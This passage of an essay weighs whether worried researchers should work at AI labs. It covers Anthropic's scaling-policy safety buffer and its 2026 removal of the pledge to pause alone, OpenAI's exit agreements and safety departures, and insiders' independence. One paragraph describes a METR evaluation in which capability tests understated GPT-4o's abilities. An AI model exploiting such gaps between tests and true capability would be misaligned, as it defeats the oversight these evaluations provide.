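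The safety buffer was meant to allow for such mistakes. Wiblin told Joseph that Mowshowitz, in a blog post on the policy, had called it too small. Effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, and the buffer put the red line six times above the yellow line. A model that just missed the yellow line at one test could therefore be within a factor of 1.5 of the red line by the next. If the first test had also understated the model's abilities, or if one of them improved suddenly, the model could already have crossed the red line. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to delete a model that had been very expensive to train.

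Joseph answered that the difference between Claude 2 and Claude 3 was bigger than the gap the policy allowed, and that the size of the buffer was a judgement call. This is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic would test a model more than once during an improvement that large. But he also said that nobody really knew how much effective compute separated the yellow lines from the red ones, so the factor of six was a guess. He said the clearest sign that the buffer was too small would be a model that had passed straight through it. Mowshowitz's criticism therefore seems right. A wider buffer, though, would have meant more false alarms and more delay, and Joseph feared that precautions out of proportion to the danger would turn people against the policy.

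A small experiment on another lab's model shows how a test can understate a model's abilities. METR, an evaluation group that helped develop the idea of such policies, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. In August 2024 Mowshowitz passed on its summary of the results. METR reviewed about 150 of the model's failures and estimated that further training or other general methods could plausibly fix about half of them. It then took ten failed attempts and manually corrected one kind of error, in which the model abruptly drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support. Four of the ten then succeeded.

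Ten attempts is a very small sample, and METR chose an error it expected to be among the easiest to fix. Still, the result supports Joseph's worry that a model that fails a test may need only a little help to pass it, which is a reason for a wide buffer.

### The promise to stop

In the policy, Anthropic also committed to things nobody knew how to do. At the higher levels it would have to protect its models from the best state-backed hackers, and it acknowledged in the RSP that this was not yet possible. Wiblin expected the company to have to choose between pausing, possibly for years, and weakening the policy. Joseph answered that Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and make the case to governments and other companies that they should act too. He thought the case would be much easier to make once the danger was concrete, and he said that people do not have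 to follow their incentives.

Wiblin had also noticed a clause that seemed to let Anthropic proceed if a less careful competitor was far enough ahead. Joseph described it as a last resort for an extreme race, not a loophole for a company falling behind commercially.

The clause shows that the two reasons for treating Anthropic as an exception conflict. The first, strengthening the most careful lab, depends on that lab staying near the front. The second, the RSP, mattered because Anthropic promised to stop if it could not proceed safely, but stopping alone would mean falling behind. Joseph objected to an immediate pause because only the most careful labs would observe it. That objection applies equally to a later pause by Anthropic alone, unless governments or rivals join in. The company therefore had a principled reason to abandon the promise as well as a financial one.

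The first big revision, in October 2024, did not go that far. Anthropic described a long list of security measures and new safeguards against misuse, including systems that screen requests and answers in real time. Mowshowitz thought the security list was serious, although it lacked protection for key employees away from the office. He wrote that the new version had "some clear improvements", and noted that Anthropic had evidently been using the policy and editing it in response to experience.

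Mowshowitz's reservations were about how Anthropic handled its own rules. When a requirement proved hard to follow, staff did what they thought was in its spirit. He found the results sensible this time but warned against making a habit of changing rules on the fly. He also had doubts about the thresholds for ASL-3 and ASL-4. Michael Cohen, a researcher he quoted, suspected that Anthropic had not written down its ASL-4 safeguards because it could not find satisfactory ones without fundamentally changing its approach.

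In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. This counts in Joseph's favour, because the company acted without waiting for proof of danger. However, the safeguards were ready, so the decision did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a product if they were not.

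Version 3.0 of the policy, of 24 February 2026, removed the firm commitment to stop. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it no longer promises to halt on its own whenever the second kind are missing. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks. The company argued that halting alone would do little good while less careful competitors carried on, which is close to the problem Wiblin had raised with Joseph.

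Joseph had said that people should trust Anthropic less if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought was silly and that really added risk. Not everyone will think this change silly, since a promise that the company would have broken in a crisis protected nobody, and it is better to learn that in advance. But Mowshowitz was right to doubt how Anthropic would react when the rules became difficult. Joseph had also told listeners in 2024 that the company should pause if it could not make its models safe, and less than two years later it withdrew its commitment to pause alone.

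Whether to take a capabilities job at Anthropic now depends less on the policy and more on the people who run the company. In 2024, an applicant could reason that even if their work brought dangerous models closer, a written rule would stop the company from going too far. Without that rule, the main protection inside Anthropic is the willingness of its leaders and staff to object, so Mowshowitz's condition that employees be ready to walk out matters more than it did then.

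## Whether insiders keep their independence

Employees can restrain a lab only if they stay independent of it, which means being able to keep their own judgement about the company, say what they think, and leave if they have to. Mowshowitz's conditions for a job at Anthropic require all three. An employee who has adopted the company's view finds nothing to object to. One who sees a problem but keeps quiet contributes labour without restraining the lab. If an employee complains but cannot afford to resign, managers can wait for the complaints to stop.

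### How people lose it

Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that recruits absorb a company's culture far more than they expect. They spend every day trying to improve the models, surrounded by people who are excited about them, and their stock options give them a reason to change their minds. He thought it "completely unrealistic" to expect to leave after three years as the same person.

Wiblin, who was arguing for joining, said that few employees with a minority view will make an argument that all their colleagues are going to hate. They can always find a plausible reason to wait until they have more influence, and by then they may no longer hold the view, because nobody around them does. Mowshowitz agreed that by default "your moment never comes" and the lab has gained one more worker.

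Mowshowitz thought that even insiders who did speak up would not be credible. Someone who works every day on building general AI, he argued, can hardly tell a colleague that the job is horribly bad. "You're obviously a hypocrite," he said. But that charge fits only people who think their own work makes things worse. An employee can consistently tell colleagues that the whole industry should slow down and that one person's resignation would achieve nothing.

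The claim about culture draws on Mowshowitz's book-length series of posts on "immoral mazes", which he based on *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of managers in large American corporations. In his account, many middle managers compete for a few senior posts, and because everyone assumes they are all about equally good at the actual work, politics decides who gets ahead. Managers then look for allies who care about advancement as much as they do, and they distrust anyone with other commitments, such as a family, a hobby or a moral objection. The people who rise have taught themselves to want what the organisation rewards. Mowshowitz thinks the trouble starts once a company has three levels of hierarchy and gets much worse at four and again at five, where some managers never deal directly with either the boss or the people doing the work.

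In the interview he added that some of this might not apply to OpenAI, which was new, moved fast and was "not broken in some of these ways". He also wrote in the series that a software engineer who receives specific tasks and codes them is probably mostly fine, because the pressure falls on people who manage others and want to rise. If so, a junior engineer seeking career capital has little to fear, but someone who plans to gain influence is at much greater risk, because that person has to seek promotion. The theory rests largely on the managers Jackall studied and Mowshowitz's own jobs, and nobody has measured how common the effect is, at AI companies or elsewhere.

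### The case for influence from inside

Wiblin feared that if people worried about AI stayed away from the labs, only the unworried would work there. Mowshowitz responded by stating the argument in general terms, as taking a job doing X because otherwise only people who approve of X would do it. He thought anyone who applied it to other examples, such as working on a factory farm, would see how poor it was.

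Wiblin objected to that comparison on the grounds that opinions about AI are less fixed than opinions about meat. But if colleagues are open to persuasion, so is the worried recruit, and the colleagues are more numerous. Wiblin accepted this, and said the hope of influence would not by itself be a strong reason to take such a job, though it might work for the right person in the right position. Amanda Askell's phrase "I can change him", which Mowshowitz had quoted in *AI #78*, fits this plan because it requires the recruit to change colleagues' opinions without being changed by them.

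Selection at hiring and persuasion on the job can leave a lab with much the same share of worried staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 unworried people work at a lab and 100 worried people could join them. If half of the 100 stay away, about 5% of the staff are worried. If all of them join and a fifth of those still worried change their minds each year, 51 are still worried after three years. That is also about 5%, but the lab has 50 more workers than in the first case. To offset the 49 who changed their minds, the worried recruits would have to win over as many of their 900 colleagues in three years, or about one for every two recruits. That isn't absurd, and Wiblin's optimism amounts to thinking that they could.

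The board dispute of November 2023 was his main evidence that staff opinion matters. The threat to leave worked because so many employees made it at once and had somewhere else to go. A worried minority would have less of both advantages. The staff also had money at stake, because they were waiting for a chance to sell some of their shares. The episode therefore shows that employees can force a decision when it is in their financial interest, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so for the sake of safety and against their own interests.

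Mowshowitz later suggested that the board also lost because former employees who might have supported its case against Altman were under agreements not to criticise the company. He thought it at least plausible that the dismissal would have stuck if they had been free to talk. This is speculation, but the agreements were real and came to light six months after the dispute.

### The departures from OpenAI

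In *OpenAI*, a post of 20 May 2024, Mowshowitz named seven safety researchers who had left the company in the previous six months. They included both leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had numbered about 20 people, and not all seven necessarily belonged to it. OpenAI had fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

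John Schulman, a cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated team. By late August he had left too, and Fortune (2024) listed seven other recent departures. Most of the people on these lists gave no public reason for leaving, so the lists alone can't show how many left over safety.

Leike explained his departure, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He had been there for about three years, long enough that Mowshowitz would have expected him to change, but he left still believing that the company was not taking the danger seriously enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

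These cases weaken the claim that insiders lose their judgement, but only for safety roles. Leike worked on alignment with colleagues who shared his worries, whereas a capabilities researcher works on improving the product. Resignations are also a biased sample. Someone who joined a capabilities team worried and gradually stopped worrying has no reason to resign or post an explanation, so the people Mowshowitz had in mind would be missing from the resignations.

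Leike's case supports Mowshowitz on influence. Leike was an executive with a famous co-lead and a public promise of computing power, but he still could not get what his team needed. A new recruit on a capabilities team would have had much less bargaining power.

### The exit terms

The evidence about speaking out is worse. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that worked like shares, and many earned more from these than from their salaries. Staff could sell the units only at events the company organised. The paperwork they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including those already earned.

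A general release is normally just a promise not to sue. In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's version also banned former employees for life from criticising the company, even using public information, and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Mowshowitz went through her findings at length. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting at risk equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. One person close to the company told Piper they knew of no one who had refused before him.

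Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Mowshowitz did not believe Altman's claim of ignorance. He was also unimpressed that OpenAI had never used the power, since a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone complies. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, and it released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual, but it kept its control over who could sell units.

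This supports Mowshowitz's conclusion that insiders go quiet, but in April he had expected colleagues and culture to silence them, and here a contract did. A company can remove a clause much more easily than it can change its culture, and Piper found that the other leading AI labs had no similar policy, although Anthropic later faced criticism over its own secret non-disparagement agreements. The terms also give reason to reconsider the years before 2024, when few former employees criticised OpenAI and many people presumably found that mildly reassuring.

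Kokotajlo's refusal complicates Mowshowitz's case, because it helped to expose the terms and free other people to speak, and Kokotajlo could do this only because he had worked there. In another post that month, Mowshowitz asked whether this was an argument for joining after all. He thought it was not, because everyone else had signed, and he told readers not to assume that they would be as brave with so much money at stake. He expected a typical recruit to start playing along to avoid being shut out of decisions and never stop.

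By this point he was stricter about OpenAI than in April, when he accepted safety roles at any lab the applicant had evaluated. He now warned that OpenAI would use even safety work to advance capabilities, and would use the presence of safety researchers to improve its reputation and attract recruits. He advised against working there even for people who thought the fears about AI were overblown, because the company could use their equity as leverage over them. He also noted that anyone who can get a job at OpenAI can get plenty of others. Leaving would therefore cost most of these employees shares rather than their livelihood, so Mowshowitz's condition is demanding but not unreasonable.

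His rule has a drawback that he did not address. The employees who follow it best leave first, and each departure makes the lab's staff less worried on average, which is the outcome Wiblin feared. Resigning is still worthwhile if it changes the company's behaviour or informs the public. The public learned a good deal from the resignations in 2024, but OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team anyway.

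### Carlsmith and Karnofsky at Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 is a better test of whether people keep their judgement, because he wrote down what he believed before he started. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He also thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He was joining to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude, and because he thought the company probably did more good than harm. His role is closer to safety than to capabilities.

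He also prepared for most of the pressures Mowshowitz had described. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval to write about his work there, but could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He planned to keep talking to people with different views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. If he could not write as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to go. He declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of his colleagues, since he might learn something. That is sensible, but if his views do move, outsiders will struggle to tell whether he has learned something or simply absorbed his colleagues' views.

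Readers of Carlsmith's essay argued mostly about his equity. One asked why he would accept shares that would lose value if he reported that a model was unsafe, when his work might show exactly that. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and acknowledged that his reasons for accepting it were not all charitable. He mentioned donations, but also security, freedom in his later career, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He said he would take the shares for now and might give them up later.

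An Anthropic employee who held equity said that the equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they worried more about the influence of their social circle, the status of the job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both may be right. If the employee is right, refusing equity would remove only a small part of the pressure, and Mowshowitz's point about culture matters more than his point about stock options.

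Another participant in the discussion suggested that equity could make an employee more persuasive inside the company. An employee with shares who argues for a costly precaution can tell colleagues that it will hurt them all equally. This is a fair reply to Mowshowitz's claim that insiders have no credibility, although outsiders would probably still trust a critic without shares more.

Carlsmith's case so far weakens the claim that insiders must stop speaking out, since he published severe criticism of Anthropic as he joined it. It is too early to tell whether he will keep his judgement. His case also shows a selection effect, since he chose Anthropic partly because its attitudes were closer to his own than its competitors' were. He was cautious about influence, and distrusted any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

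Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has told Wiblin when he would stop. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be involved and would turn to safety research. If nobody could tell whether a powerful model was dangerous, his decision would depend on whether a pause might persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on. To judge which was more likely, he would ask his policy team and people who knew the other companies.

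Karnofsky has therefore kept a condition for stopping, which counts against the idea that insiders lose all independence. But most real decisions would probably be uncertain cases between the clear ones, where he would rely on colleagues for a political judgement and a shared company outlook could most easily mislead him. His ties to Anthropic also make it impossible to say how much the job has shaped his opinions.

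### The 2026 employee statement

In 2026 more than a thousand lab employees signed a statement asking the US government to help pace the development of AI. This is the best evidence against Mowshowitz's picture of insiders who wait for a moment that never comes. It also weakens Wiblin's fear that labs would end up with no worried employees, though it doesn't show whether the signatories were worried before they joined or became worried afterward. If many became worried afterward, persuasion inside the labs can go the way Wiblin hoped.

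However, signing with a thousand others is much safer than objecting alone in a meeting, and a request to the government does not require anyone to oppose their employer. Government limits could bind competitors too, so employees could support them without asking their company to fall behind. The signatories also did not have to stop the work whose pace concerned them. Continuing it is consistent with thinking that only a coordinated slowdown would help, though Mowshowitz might call it hypocrisy. The statement is good evidence that many employees can still voice a concern, but weak evidence that they would resign over it.
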